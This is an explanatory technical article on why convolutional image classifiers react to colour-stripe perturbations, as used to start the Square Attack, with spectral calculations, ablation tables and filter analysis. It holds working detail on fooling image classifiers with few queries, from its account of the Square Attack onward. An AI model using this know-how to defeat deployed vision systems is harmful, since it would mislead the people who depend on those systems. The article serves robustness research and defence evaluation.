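# Colour stripes and high-frequency sensitivity in image classifiers

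## What are colour stripes, and what does high frequency mean in an image?

Colour stripes are a pattern that researchers add to a photograph to test or fool a program that classifies images. Each stripe is vertical, one pixel wide and as tall as the picture. It shifts the red, green and blue values of its column by a small fixed amount, each randomly up or down. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses these stripes as the starting point of an attack on image classifiers and reports that convolutional networks, then the standard neural networks for images, are "particularly sensitive" to them. For a fuller discussion, it refers readers to work on high-frequency perturbations, which are patterns that change over very short distances.

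The remark bears on one of the older puzzles in the field, which is why a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs often gives a wrong answer after a carefully chosen change too small for a person to notice. If networks react strongly to fine patterns in general, that might explain some or all of this. Judging the idea requires knowing what such a classifier computes, what counts as a small change, and what "high frequency" means in an image.

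### Images, classifiers and attacks

A digital colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes it as a single array with dimensions for height, width and colour channel; in the common 8-bit format, every value lies between 0 and 255. Research on classifiers usually rescales these values to between 0 and 1. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A network for ImageNet typically takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers.

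A convolutional classifier turns those numbers into one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in all three channels has 27 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at that position and adds up the products. Then it slides the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. This produces a new grid of numbers, with large values where the patch matched the filter. A layer contains many filters, and later layers apply their own filters to the grids from earlier layers. Between layers there is a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero.

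Strides larger than 1 and pooling both shrink the grids along the way. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so a grid 224 values wide becomes one about 112 wide. Pooling replaces each small block of values with its largest value or its average. The filters come from training rather than hand design. Training adjusts their weights a little at a time until the scores fit the labels of the training images.

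A perturbation is a pattern that someone adds to an image before it reaches the classifier. The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation allowed, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues set the budget at 0.05 in the l-infinity norm and at 5 in the l2 norm in their main ImageNet tests, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An l-infinity budget of 0.05 lets every value in the image shift by about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. An l2 budget of 5 allows a shift of only about 3 steps if the attacker spreads it evenly, but the attacker could instead use it to move 25 values from 0 to 1. This is consistent with Andriushchenko and colleagues' observation that l2 attacks tend to find much more localised perturbations.

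An adversarial example is an image, changed within the budget, on which a classifier that was right becomes wrong. In symbols, if the classifier gives class $k$ the score $f_k(x)$ and correctly assigns the image $x$ to class $y$, then $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d.$$

The last condition only requires that $\hat{x}$ be a valid image, with all $d$ of its values in range. An attack can search for such an image by reducing the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative.

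An attack's method depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to lower the margin. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual example, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and pulls the result back inside the budget if it has left it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the network's output, which may be the scores of all the classes or just the final decision.

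How a network was trained also matters, because a finding about networks with standard training may not hold for those with adversarial training, or vice versa. Standard training uses ordinary images, perhaps flipped or cropped, without adversarial examples or added noise. Adversarial training creates adversarial examples against the network as it learns, often with PGD, and trains it on those images with their correct labels.

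### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats per pixel. Alternating light and dark bands that are each 50 pixels wide repeat every 100 pixels, so their frequency is 0.01 cycles per pixel. The maximum along a row or column is 0.5 cycles per pixel, for a pattern that alternates at every pixel.

Photographs do not repeat, of course. But one can still break them up into patterns that do. As Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, explain, the Fourier transform decomposes an image into a weighted sum of sinusoids and gives, for each frequency, how much of that sinusoid the image contains. For one colour channel of an image with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

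$$f(i,j)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1} A(u,v)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(ui+vj)}{N}+\varphi(u,v)\right).$$

Here $u$ is the number of cycles from top to bottom, $v$ the number of cycles from left to right, $A$ the strength of the wave and $\varphi$ its shift. Each wave keeps the same value along parallel straight lines, as MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* derives, so it looks like a set of soft bands. The bands are vertical if $u=0$, horizontal if $v=0$ and slanted otherwise. Indices above $N/2$ represent negative frequencies. On a grid 224 pixels wide, for example, a wave with 223 cycles takes the same values as one with a single cycle in the opposite direction. The frequencies therefore run from −0.5 to 0.5 cycles per pixel.

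The power of a wave is $A^2$, and the powers of all the waves make up the image's spectrum. Up to a constant factor, the total power equals the sum of the squared pixel values, which is the square of the l2 norm. We can therefore measure a perturbation's energy by its squared l2 norm and see which frequencies contain that energy.

In natural images, most of the power is at low frequencies. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains this in discussing photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park. Large structures such as tree trunks contribute power at low frequencies, while details such as leaves add power at higher ones. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) treat this decline in power as one of the basic properties of natural images and show it for CIFAR-10, a standard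 set of very small photographs. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, gives the usual approximation, that power falls off roughly as one over the frequency squared. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found an exponent close to 2 in 12,000 patches of natural photographs, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. If the exponent were exactly 2, a wave at 0.25 cycles per pixel would have 1/625 of the power of a wave at 0.01.

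In the literature on classifiers, "high frequency" is a comparative term. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) always uses "high" and "low" relative to natural images. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel, has the same expected power at all frequencies. The paper still counts it as high-frequency because photographs have so little power at the upper end of the spectrum.

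### The stripes and their spectrum

The colour stripes have an exact definition. The change to the image in channel $c$, at row $i$ and column $j$, is

$$\delta(c,i,j)=\epsilon\, s(c,j),$$

where $s(c,j)$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently for each channel and each column. The row $i$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the pattern is constant from top to bottom. Since each of the three channels goes either up or down, every column takes one of eight colour shifts. Two of these make it lighter or darker, and the other six push it towards red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Where a pixel value is already close to 0 or 1 the full shift would leave the valid range, and clipping cuts it short; the calculations below ignore this.

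The natural comparison is with independent pixel noise, in which every channel of every pixel gets its own random sign. Both patterns change every value by exactly ε, so they have the same l-infinity norm and the same l2 norm, ε√150,528, or about 388ε. Limiting either norm therefore doesn't distinguish the two patterns. (At ε = 0.05 the l2 norm is 19.4, nearly four times the l2 budget of 5 mentioned above, so full-strength stripes belong to the l-infinity setting.) The stripes are more ordered because they use only 672 random signs, one for each channel of each column, while the noise uses 150,528.

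The spectrum of the stripes can be calculated from their definition. To find the strength of a given wave in one channel of a 224 by 224 image, one multiplies the wave and the image pixel by pixel and adds up the products. The stripes are constant down any column, while a wave with vertical frequency $u \neq 0$ runs through a whole number of cycles, so its positive and negative parts cancel. All the energy therefore lies in the 224 upright waves, which have $u=0$.

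For these, all 224 rows contribute the same amount, and the strength is 224 times that of a single row of random signs. A single row has expected power $224\,\epsilon^2$ at every horizontal frequency, because the products of signs from different columns average out to zero. The expected power of the stripes is thus

$$224^2 \times 224\,\epsilon^2 = 224^3\epsilon^2$$

at each of the 224 horizontal frequencies, and nothing anywhere else. Independent pixel noise has an expected power of $224^2\epsilon^2$ at each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 possible waves. Both totals are $224^4\epsilon^2$, as they must be for patterns with the same l2 norm. But the stripes pack that energy into one wave in every 224, so each of these waves carries 224 times the power it has in the noise, or about 15 times the strength. The spread over horizontal frequencies is even only in expectation. In any one draw of the stripes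 some of the 224 waves will come out much stronger than others.

The stripes are a high-frequency pattern only in comparison with photographs. Of their 224 horizontal frequencies, 111 lie below 0.25 cycles per pixel (ignoring the sign), 111 lie above it and two fall exactly on it. Half of the energy is in the upper part of the range and half in the lower. A photograph whose power followed the inverse-square law exactly would have roughly 15 per cent of its energy above 0.25, excluding its average brightness and counting slanted waves by their overall frequency. Independent pixel noise, counted the same way, has about 80 per cent of its energy above 0.25.

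The stripes have much more fine structure than a photograph but a good deal less than independent pixel noise. One-pixel stripes that strictly alternated in sign would put all their energy at a frequency of 0.5, but the signs here are random, so neighbouring columns often share a sign and form broader bands. If a network reacts more strongly to stripes than to independent pixel noise of the same size, the amount of high-frequency energy cannot be the whole reason, since the noise has more. The explanation would have to involve the order in the pattern or the particular frequencies at which the energy is concentrated.

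Like the noise, the stripes also differ from photographs in colour. The three channels of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, but the signs of the stripes are independent in each channel. As a result, only a third of the stripes' expected energy makes columns lighter or darker overall, and the other two thirds goes into differences between the channels.

### Sensitivity and reliance

Two kinds of test show whether a band of frequencies matters to a classifier, and their results can differ. One adds a pattern from that band to the image and measures how much the output changes, which is the model's sensitivity to the band. The other removes the band from the image and measures how much accuracy falls, which shows how much the model relies on information that was already there. Colour-stripe experiments measure sensitivity, so a large change in output doesn't show whether the network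 uses fine detail heavily or hardly at all.

To measure sensitivity, Yin and colleagues add Fourier basis noise, a perturbation made of a single wave with a fixed l2 norm, and record the error rate. Repeating this for every frequency and direction gives a Fourier heat map, a chart with one cell for each wave. The norm must be fixed because otherwise a higher error rate might only reflect a stronger perturbation. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests models that take text and images, rather than convolutional classifiers. It both removes frequency bands from the images and, in a separate test, adds noise in one band at a time, scaled so that the average distortion per pixel is the same in every band.

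A network could be highly sensitive to a frequency band while hardly relying on it. A photograph has a lot of power at low frequencies, so a small added wave changes little in proportion, while removing the band would wipe out most of the picture. At high frequencies the photograph has little power, so removing the band may barely affect a classifier, yet an added wave of the same small size can exceed everything the photograph contained at that frequency. Whether trained networks behave this way is an empirical question.

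Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, but the models still reached more than 30 per cent accuracy. With only high frequencies left, the content was nearly invisible to a person until the researchers rescaled it for display, and accuracy was about 50 per cent. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent, so both ends of the spectrum evidently hold information about what a picture shows. However, these models could learn only from the frequencies left in their training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on whole photographs uses the same faint detail. Testing that would require filtering only the test images and leaving the trained model's weights unchanged.

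## What evidence shows that networks are especially sensitive to these stripes?

The claim that networks are especially sensitive to colour stripes comes from a single sentence in the Square Attack paper, where Andriushchenko and colleagues explain their choice of a first guess for the attack. They give no figure for this sensitivity, and the study they cite, by Yin and colleagues, uses single waves instead of stripes. The supporting evidence comes from tests elsewhere in the paper that replace the stripes with other first guesses and count how many more attempts the attack then needs.

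### How the Square Attack works

The Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores for all the classes. It works by random search, making a random change to the image and keeping it only if the result improves. Each image submitted to the classifier counts as a query, and attacks that need fewer queries are better.

The l-infinity version of the attack first submits the photograph with colour stripes added at full strength. If the classifier gets that image wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise, the attack picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each of the three colour channels. It replaces the perturbation inside the square, including any stripes, with the constant colour shift those signs define, and submits the new image. It keeps the square if the margin of the correct class has fallen and restores the previous perturbation if not. It repeats these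 steps until the margin is negative or it reaches its query limit, which is 10,000 in the main experiments.

Except where pixel values are near 0 or 1, the perturbation equals +ε or −ε everywhere. In each update, the attack adds either 2ε or −2ε to each channel inside the square, then clips the result to between −ε and +ε. Adding 2ε turns −ε into +ε, and values already at +ε are clipped back to +ε, so the whole square ends up at +ε. The attack is designed this way because Andriushchenko and colleagues, like earlier researchers, observed that successful l-infinity perturbations usually have almost all their values at these two extremes.

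The squares also shrink as the search goes on. In the ImageNet tests, the first squares cover 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image, so they are 50 pixels wide. Their area halves after 10, 50 and 200 queries, and then five more times, until they are 3 pixels wide.

### Stripes against other starting patterns

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran an ablation study, changing one part of the design at a time to find out what each contributes. They attacked a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) with standard training, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of ε = 0.05. The attack eventually succeeded from every starting pattern on every image that the network had classified correctly, so the patterns differ only in how quickly the attack succeeded.

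| Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Independent pixel noise | 91 | 26 |

The paper calls the last of these "uniform" random and defines the term only for its l2 attack, where every value gets its own random sign. The l-infinity version presumably does the same at full strength. If so, it has the same size as the stripes in both norms, and the comparison is fair. Starting from vertical stripes instead of noise reduced the average number of queries by a fifth and the median by more than half.

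Random search gives slightly different results each time, so these gaps need to be compared with the variation between runs. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the standard attack averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, and its median was 11 with a standard deviation of 1. The paper does not report this variation for the other starting patterns, but if it is even roughly similar, a gap of 15 queries at the median is far too large to be chance.

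Query counts measure sensitivity only indirectly, because they combine the effects of the starting pattern and everything that came after it. A starting pattern could save queries because it lowers the margin at once, as the claim about sensitivity implies, or because squares improve it more easily.

Another pair of rows in the ablation provides a little more evidence. In these runs, each update changed as many pixels as a square would, but scattered them over the image and gave every value its own sign. This made the search much weaker. Stripes cut its median from 132 queries to 48 but did not improve its average, which was 401 with stripes and 393 with noise.

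A few images that need many queries can raise the average without affecting the median. Even in the standard attack, with its median of 11 and average of 73, the slower half of the images must have needed at least 135 queries each on average. So the head start from the stripes seems to matter most for images that are already easy to push over the boundary. With the scattered updates, it made no visible difference to the total number of queries, which depends mostly on the difficult images. This is what one would expect if the stripes move the margin a fair way in one step. It is weaker evidence that they expose a weakness which the rest of the attack then exploits.

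The gap between vertical and horizontal stripes is harder to explain. Horizontal stripes are the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees, with the same norms, the same random colours and the same amount of energy at each distance from zero frequency. If only high-frequency energy mattered, the two should do equally well, yet the median was 11 for vertical stripes and 18 for horizontal ones. Horizontal stripes gave only about half as much improvement over noise as vertical ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues offer no explanation. Photographs may differ in the two directions, or the network may have learned filters that do, but one test on one network isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

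Randomly placed squares have much less fine detail than noise. Their average was nearly the same as for noise (90 against 91), but their median was lower (20 against 26) and close to that of horizontal stripes. Evidently, some of the benefit of a good start doesn't require one-pixel detail.

### How often stripes fool a network on their own

One result comes close to measuring the effect of the stripes directly. On VGG-16-BN, an older type of convolutional network, the median number of queries was 1. The first query contains only the stripes, so the stripes alone fooled this network on at least half of the images it had classified correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude from this that starting with stripes is particularly effective on this model.

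By the same reasoning, the stripes alone fooled ResNet-50 and Inception v3, the third network in the main comparison, less than half the time, since their medians were 11 and 24. The paper also covers three networks with dilated convolutions, in which the weights of a filter are spaced apart so that it covers a wider area. Their medians were 12, 7 and 6, so only one of the six networks was wrong on half of its images after the stripes alone.

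Even for VGG-16-BN, the paper doesn't report how often the network fails when the first query contains independent pixel noise of the same size. A median of 1 query therefore shows that the network is easy to fool at this budget, but not that it is especially sensitive to stripes. It may be easy to fool in general. A rival attack by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud divides the perturbation into a grid of tiles, much coarser than one-pixel stripes, and sets each tile to plus or minus ε. It needed a median of 2 queries on VGG-16-BN and 20 on each of the other two networks.

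A direct test would add stripes to one copy of each image in a set and independent pixel noise of equal size to another, then compare the two error rates. This would take little compute and require no search. The paper doesn't tabulate an error rate for stripes alone, so readers have to infer the size of the sensitivity from how quickly an attack finishes.

### Smaller perturbations

Almost all of this evidence comes from perturbations that a person can see. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the perturbations at ε = 0.05 as visible, and chose that budget because other papers on black-box attacks used it. When they lowered it to 4/255, which they consider imperceptible, the attack still succeeded on more than 99 per cent of images for VGG and ResNet-50 and on about 95 per cent for Inception v3, but the median number of queries rose to 115 for VGG, 213 for ResNet-50 and 391 for Inception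 v3.

At the smaller budget, therefore, stripes alone fooled even VGG on fewer than half of the images. They may still have been a better starting point than noise, but the paper has no ablation at 4/255 to test this. This is a serious gap for using stripes to explain adversarial examples, because the puzzling examples are those in which people cannot see the changes to the image.

The l2 version of the attack gives a rough idea of how weak stripes perform. It normally starts from a 5 by 5 grid of localised patches, but the ablation also tried stripes and independent pixel noise, both scaled to the l2 budget of 5. Spread evenly, that budget moves each value by only about 3.3 steps out of 255, roughly a quarter of the strength of the stripes in the l-infinity test. At this strength, stripes had no detectable advantage over noise. The attack took an average of 655 queries with stripes and 660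 with noise, and the medians were 186 and 187. The grid of patches did better than either, with an average of 616 and a median of 170.

The result rules out a large, general benefit from starting with stripes, but it does not prove that weak stripes are no better than weak noise. The l2 attack is slow, and its median varied with a standard deviation of 8 over ten seeds, so a head start of 15 queries, like the one in the l-infinity test, would be hard to see. The later steps also differ, because the l2 attack moves its limited budget around the image and quickly concentrates it in a few places. The authors similarly conclude that the choice of start matters little for the l2 attack.

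### Order matters in the updates too

The ablation also varied the squares used in the later steps of the attack, starting from vertical stripes each time. These tests are relevant to whether a network reacts to fine detail or to order, although they don't test the stripes themselves.

| Update | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square, one sign per colour channel | 73 | 11 |
| Rectangle, one sign per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
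| Square, one sign for all channels | 129 | 18 |
| Square, independent sign for every value | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Scattered pixels, independent sign for every value | 401 | 48 |

A square filled with one colour took fewer than half as many queries on average as the same square filled with noise. Both squares change the same values within the same budget, but the noisy one has far more high-frequency energy. A single-colour square 50 pixels wide has about four fifths of its energy at frequencies below 0.02 cycles per pixel both horizontally and vertically, where most of a photograph's power also lies. Scattering the same number of changed pixels over the image, which removes their order, increased the number of queries more than any other change.

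Each accepted square replaces the stripes in one region of the starting pattern with a flat patch, and the attack makes rapid progress this way. If fine detail mattered most, these replacements should usually weaken the perturbation. However, the attack keeps only the squares that help, so its progress doesn't mean that a typical flat patch is stronger than a typical piece of stripe.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring constant squares. For a small update δ, the change in the margin is approximately the inner product of δ with the gradient, which means multiplying the two value by value and adding up the products. Earlier work had observed that neighbouring values of the gradient are often similar. Suppose, as an extreme case, that in one colour channel the gradient has the same value $g$ throughout a square $h$ pixels wide. If the update also has a constant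 sign there, all $h^2$ products add up and the margin changes by

$$2\epsilon\, h^2\, |g|.$$

If every pixel has its own random sign, most of the products cancel. A sum of $h^2$ random signs typically has size about $h$, so the margin changes by roughly $2\epsilon\, h\, |g|$. For a square 50 pixels wide, the constant update is about 50 times as effective. Real gradients are much less regular than this, so the measured advantage is much smaller, a factor of about two in queries.

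The argument for why squares should work better than noise does not rely on high frequencies. The paper has no corresponding derivation for the stripes. Because the stripes are constant in one direction and random in the other, the argument can apply to them only in part.

Colour also matters. When all three channels had to share a sign, so that each square could only lighten or darken the picture, the average rose from 73 to 129. Whether the channels could shift separately mattered nearly as much as whether the squares were flat or noisy. The stripes can also shift the channels separately, but the ablation includes no black-and-white stripes, so we don't know how much of their effect depends on colour.

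### Later use of the stripes

The Square Attack has been influential, mainly as a way of checking defences. Some defences only hide the gradient, which defeats attacks that follow it without making the classifier more robust. The Square Attack avoids this problem because it uses random search, which doesn't need the gradient. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, a set of attacks for testing whether a model is as robust as its makers believe. The AutoAttack version has a limit of 5,000 queries and a different schedule of square sizes (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021, *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*).

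Success in AutoAttack is weak evidence about the effect of stripes, however. The attack's first squares cover 80 per cent of the image. Such a square would be 29 pixels wide on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photograph, and accepting one would erase about four fifths of any starting pattern. The attack also typically runs for hundreds or thousands of queries on robustly trained models, so the effect of the first query is hard to find in the final result.

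To replace the hand-made choices in the Square Attack with learned ones, Yatsura and colleagues trained two small neural networks to choose the size and colour of each square from the attack's progress so far. They kept the stripes as the starting pattern and concentrated on the updates, because these govern every step except the first. They therefore did not test whether another starting pattern would work better than stripes, although one could in principle be learned in the same way.

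The later steps of the original attack left room for improvement. With ε = 0.05 and only 500 queries, that attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training from 77.3 per cent to 8.8 per cent. The learned version, using the same kind of start, reduced it to 2.9 per cent.

Against one robustly trained CIFAR-10 model, the controller learned to choose black and white squares about 18 per cent of the time each, compared with 12.5 per cent for an even choice among the eight colours. It chose blue and yellow about as often as chance and the other four less often. So uniformly random colours are probably not the best choice for every model, though this result again concerns squares, and the model was trained differently from the one in the original ablation.

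*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) uses the stripes with consensus-based optimisation, a method that keeps a group of candidate solutions and repeatedly draws them towards a weighted average that favours the best ones. In one set of experiments, each candidate was a list of positions and sizes for 50 squares, which the program placed on top of a fixed image of vertical stripes. The paper repeats the observation that starting from stripes significantly improves the Square Attack, but does not compare stripes with any other starting point.

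Two of the search methods in these experiments again had a median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN. The medians cover only successful attacks, and these two methods failed on 15 and 18 per cent of the images, so the first query fooled the network on at least about two fifths of all the images. This fits the original finding but doesn't isolate the effect of the stripes, because the first query also contained squares.

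### Tests of other ordered patterns

Research on universal perturbations comes closest to testing stripes without a separate search for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the predictions for many images. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tried to make one from stripes, on the grounds that early convolutional layers respond strongly to them. Their attack is more restricted than the Square Attack because it can use only the predicted class, not the scores.

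At each step, the attack picks one colour channel and a diagonal line one pixel wide that wraps around at the edge of the image. It tries both raising and lowering the values along the line, together with a share of its earlier changes, and keeps the version that fools the classifier on more of a set of sample images. It then rescales the pattern to the permitted l2 norm. Each change is constant along a diagonal, so their sum is too. The resulting pattern is similar to the colour stripes but runs diagonally, and its strengths come from optimisation instead of random signs.

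Wu and colleagues built such a pattern from 500 images using VGG16 and tested it on 10,000 others. It fooled VGG16 on 77 per cent of the ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly, and ResNet-50 on 43 per cent. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, its l2 norm is about four fifths that of full-strength colour stripes at ε = 0.05. Wu and colleagues also used 500 images to build an earlier kind of universal perturbation, which uses the network's gradients and has no stripe structure. At almost the same norm, it fooled VGG16 on 58 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 28 per cent.

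These rates are high for a pattern that is not tailored to the individual photograph, and the ResNet-50 rate is especially striking because the pattern was made for a different network. However, these stripes were optimised, and random ones might produce considerably lower rates.

Wu and colleagues compared their stripe updates with two alternatives only on MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The stripes fooled the classifier on 83 per cent of images, against 68 per cent for an established evolutionary search method and 45 per cent for random sampling, at similar norms. This does not establish that the classifier was unusually sensitive to stripes, because the stripe search also had fewer values to set. On an image 28 pixels wide, a pattern that is constant along diagonals has only 28 values, while an unrestricted pattern has 784. The stripe search may have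 done better within the 500 steps available for that reason alone.

Other evidence comes from comparing an ordered pattern with random noise, which mostly avoids optimisation. *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (2019) used Gabor noise, a texture made of many small patches of parallel waves, and scored each pattern by a percentage it calls "universal evasion". On ResNet-50, the quartiles of this score were 44, 47 and 50 per cent for Gabor noise and all about 26 per cent for random noise. On Inception v3, they ranged from 33 to 37 per cent for Gabor noise and were about 13 per cent for random noise.

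Even at the lower quartile, Gabor noise scored well above random noise on both networks, so a few lucky patterns are unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that these networks react more to at least one kind of ordered texture than to random noise. It is less certain how far this extends to colour stripes, because Gabor noise has waves of a chosen width and direction, while the stripes spread their energy evenly over all horizontal frequencies.

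## Why would a convolutional network react to stripes more than to ordinary noise?

Convolutional networks could react more strongly to an ordered pattern than to independent pixel noise for two reasons. Many of their filters have neighbouring weights with the same sign, so a pattern whose neighbouring values also share a sign produces a larger response. Later layers also combine one filter's responses at many positions, and responses that agree add up while random ones mostly cancel. For a linear layer, which only multiplies and adds, simple algebra gives the exact size of both effects. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the results below are calculations about an idealised network, not measurements.

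### The response of one filter

Take a filter with weight $w(c,a,b)$ for channel $c$, row $a$ and column $b$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the image changes the filter's output at row $i$, column $j$ by

$$z(i,j)=\sum_{c,a,b} w(c,a,b)\,\delta(c,\,i+a,\,j+b).$$

In a linear layer this change doesn't depend on the photograph underneath. The signs in both patterns are random, so $z$ is zero on average and its variance shows how large it typically is. Under independent pixel noise every weight meets its own random sign, the products of different terms average out to zero, and

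$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{noise}}=\epsilon^2\sum_{c,a,b} w(c,a,b)^2.$$

Under the colour stripes, all the pixels in one column of one channel share a sign. The weights in that column therefore add up before the squaring:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{stripes}}=\epsilon^2\sum_{c,b}\Big(\sum_a w(c,a,b)\Big)^2.$$

The Sobel filters, two hand-designed edge detectors, make a good example. For one channel they are

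$$\text{vertical edges: }\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{horizontal edges: }\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared weights add up to 12 in both the vertical-edge filter and the horizontal-edge filter. The columns of the vertical-edge filter sum to −4, 0 and 4, and the squares of these sums add up to 32. The columns of the horizontal-edge filter all sum to zero, so it doesn't respond to vertical stripes. The same calculation works for any filter.

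| Filter (3 by 3, one channel) | Variance under noise, in units of ε² | Variance under stripes, in units of ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel, vertical edges | 12 | 32 |
| Sobel turned by 45 degrees | 12 | 18 |
| Sobel, horizontal edges | 12 | 0 |
| Every weight equal to 1 | 9 | 27 |
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | 9 | 3 |

The vertical-edge filter's typical response to stripes is about 1.6 times its typical response to noise (a ratio of √(32/12)). Stripes also produce the largest possible response, 8ε in size, half the time, because only the two outer columns need to have opposite signs. Noise produces it at one position in 32, because six separate signs must all match or all oppose the signs of the weights.

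The ratio of the two variances is at most the height of the filter, and it reaches that limit when the weights are constant down each column. The maximum is therefore 3 for a 3 by 3 filter and 7 for a 7 by 7 filter.

A filter with independent random weights centred on zero responds no more to stripes than to noise on average, because the expected square of a column sum equals the sum of the expected squares of its weights. Any stronger response to stripes in the first layer therefore depends on structure in its filters. Vertical edge detectors respond more to stripes, and so do smooth blobs, such as the filter with equal weights. A mixture of orientations can also respond more, since equal numbers of vertical and horizontal Sobel filters have an average response variance of 16 under stripes and 12 under noise.

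Andriushchenko and colleagues also use the first layer to justify the squares in their attack, but with a different calculation. They prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square or nearly square shape completely covers a small filter at the most positions. A square 50 pixels wide completely covers a 3 by 3 filter at 48 × 48 = 2,304 positions. This result can't explain why stripes would beat noise as a starting pattern, since both change every pixel and so completely cover the filter at every position.

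### What trained first layers contain

Trained first layers seem to contain filters that respond to stripes. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that the first layer of every vision model they examined consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a short stretch of a wave that fades towards its edges, so its weights alternate in one direction and change slowly in the other. Birchfield likewise says that trained first-layer filters often resemble Sobel filters, whatever the network's task.

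*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports similar findings from a more theoretical approach. Its network, which had an ordinary first layer, learned both Gabor-like filters and smooth, Gaussian-like ones in that layer. Both types can react more to stripes than to ordinary noise, as long as the Gabor filters are closer to vertical than horizontal.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, checked this numerically by fitting a Gabor-like formula to every filter in three well-known networks. The median error in the first layer of AlexNet was below 0.04, about the same as adding 6 per cent random noise to a perfect filter of this type would produce. The first-layer fit was worse for ResNet-50 and worst for VGG16. Some of the filters that fitted badly were essentially flat, but a flat filter still responds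 more to stripes than to ordinary noise.

The first layer alone probably doesn't explain why a version of VGG16 was the easiest network to fool with stripes in the Square Attack tests. VGG16 has the smallest first-layer filters of the three networks, at 3 by 3, and so the lowest limit on the gain.

Filter orientation might help explain why vertical stripes are more effective than horizontal ones on ResNet-50. The formula uses row sums for horizontal stripes and column sums for vertical ones, so a network with a balanced set of filters should respond equally to both. But trained networks are not necessarily balanced. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared four networks and found that the most active edge filter was horizontal in two and vertical in two. The advantage of vertical stripes could therefore be specific to one trained network and might reverse in another.

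Colour-contrast detectors respond to differences between channels, for example with positive weights in red and negative ones in blue. If the weights cancel exactly, black-and-white stripes produce no response, but colour stripes do because their channels vary independently. If a filter instead has equal weights in all three channels, its response has three times as much variance for black-and-white stripes as for colour stripes. Which kind of stripe produces the stronger response therefore depends on the mix of filters. None of this favours stripes over independent pixel noise, whose channels also vary independently.

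### Responses that agree down a column

The other effect, coherence, arises after the first layer. Because the stripes are constant from top to bottom, the filter's response $z(i,j)$ is the same in every row $i$. Averaging it down a column therefore does not reduce its variance, which remains $\epsilon^2\sum_{c,b}(\sum_a w)^2$.

With independent pixel noise the responses vary from row to row and partly cancel. If the image wraps around, so that a filter hanging over the bottom edge continues at the top, every weight meets every pixel of its column once. The average over $N$ rows then has variance

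$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{N}\sum_{c,b}\Big(\sum_a w(c,a,b)\Big)^2.$$

When a filter's response is averaged over all the rows of an image 224 pixels high, its variance under noise is exactly 1/224 of its variance under stripes. For the vertical Sobel filter, the variance is 0.14ε² under noise and 32ε² under stripes, so the averaged responses typically differ in size by a factor of 15. Averaging over only 8 rows still leaves a large gap, with a variance of 3.6ε² under noise and 32ε² under stripes.

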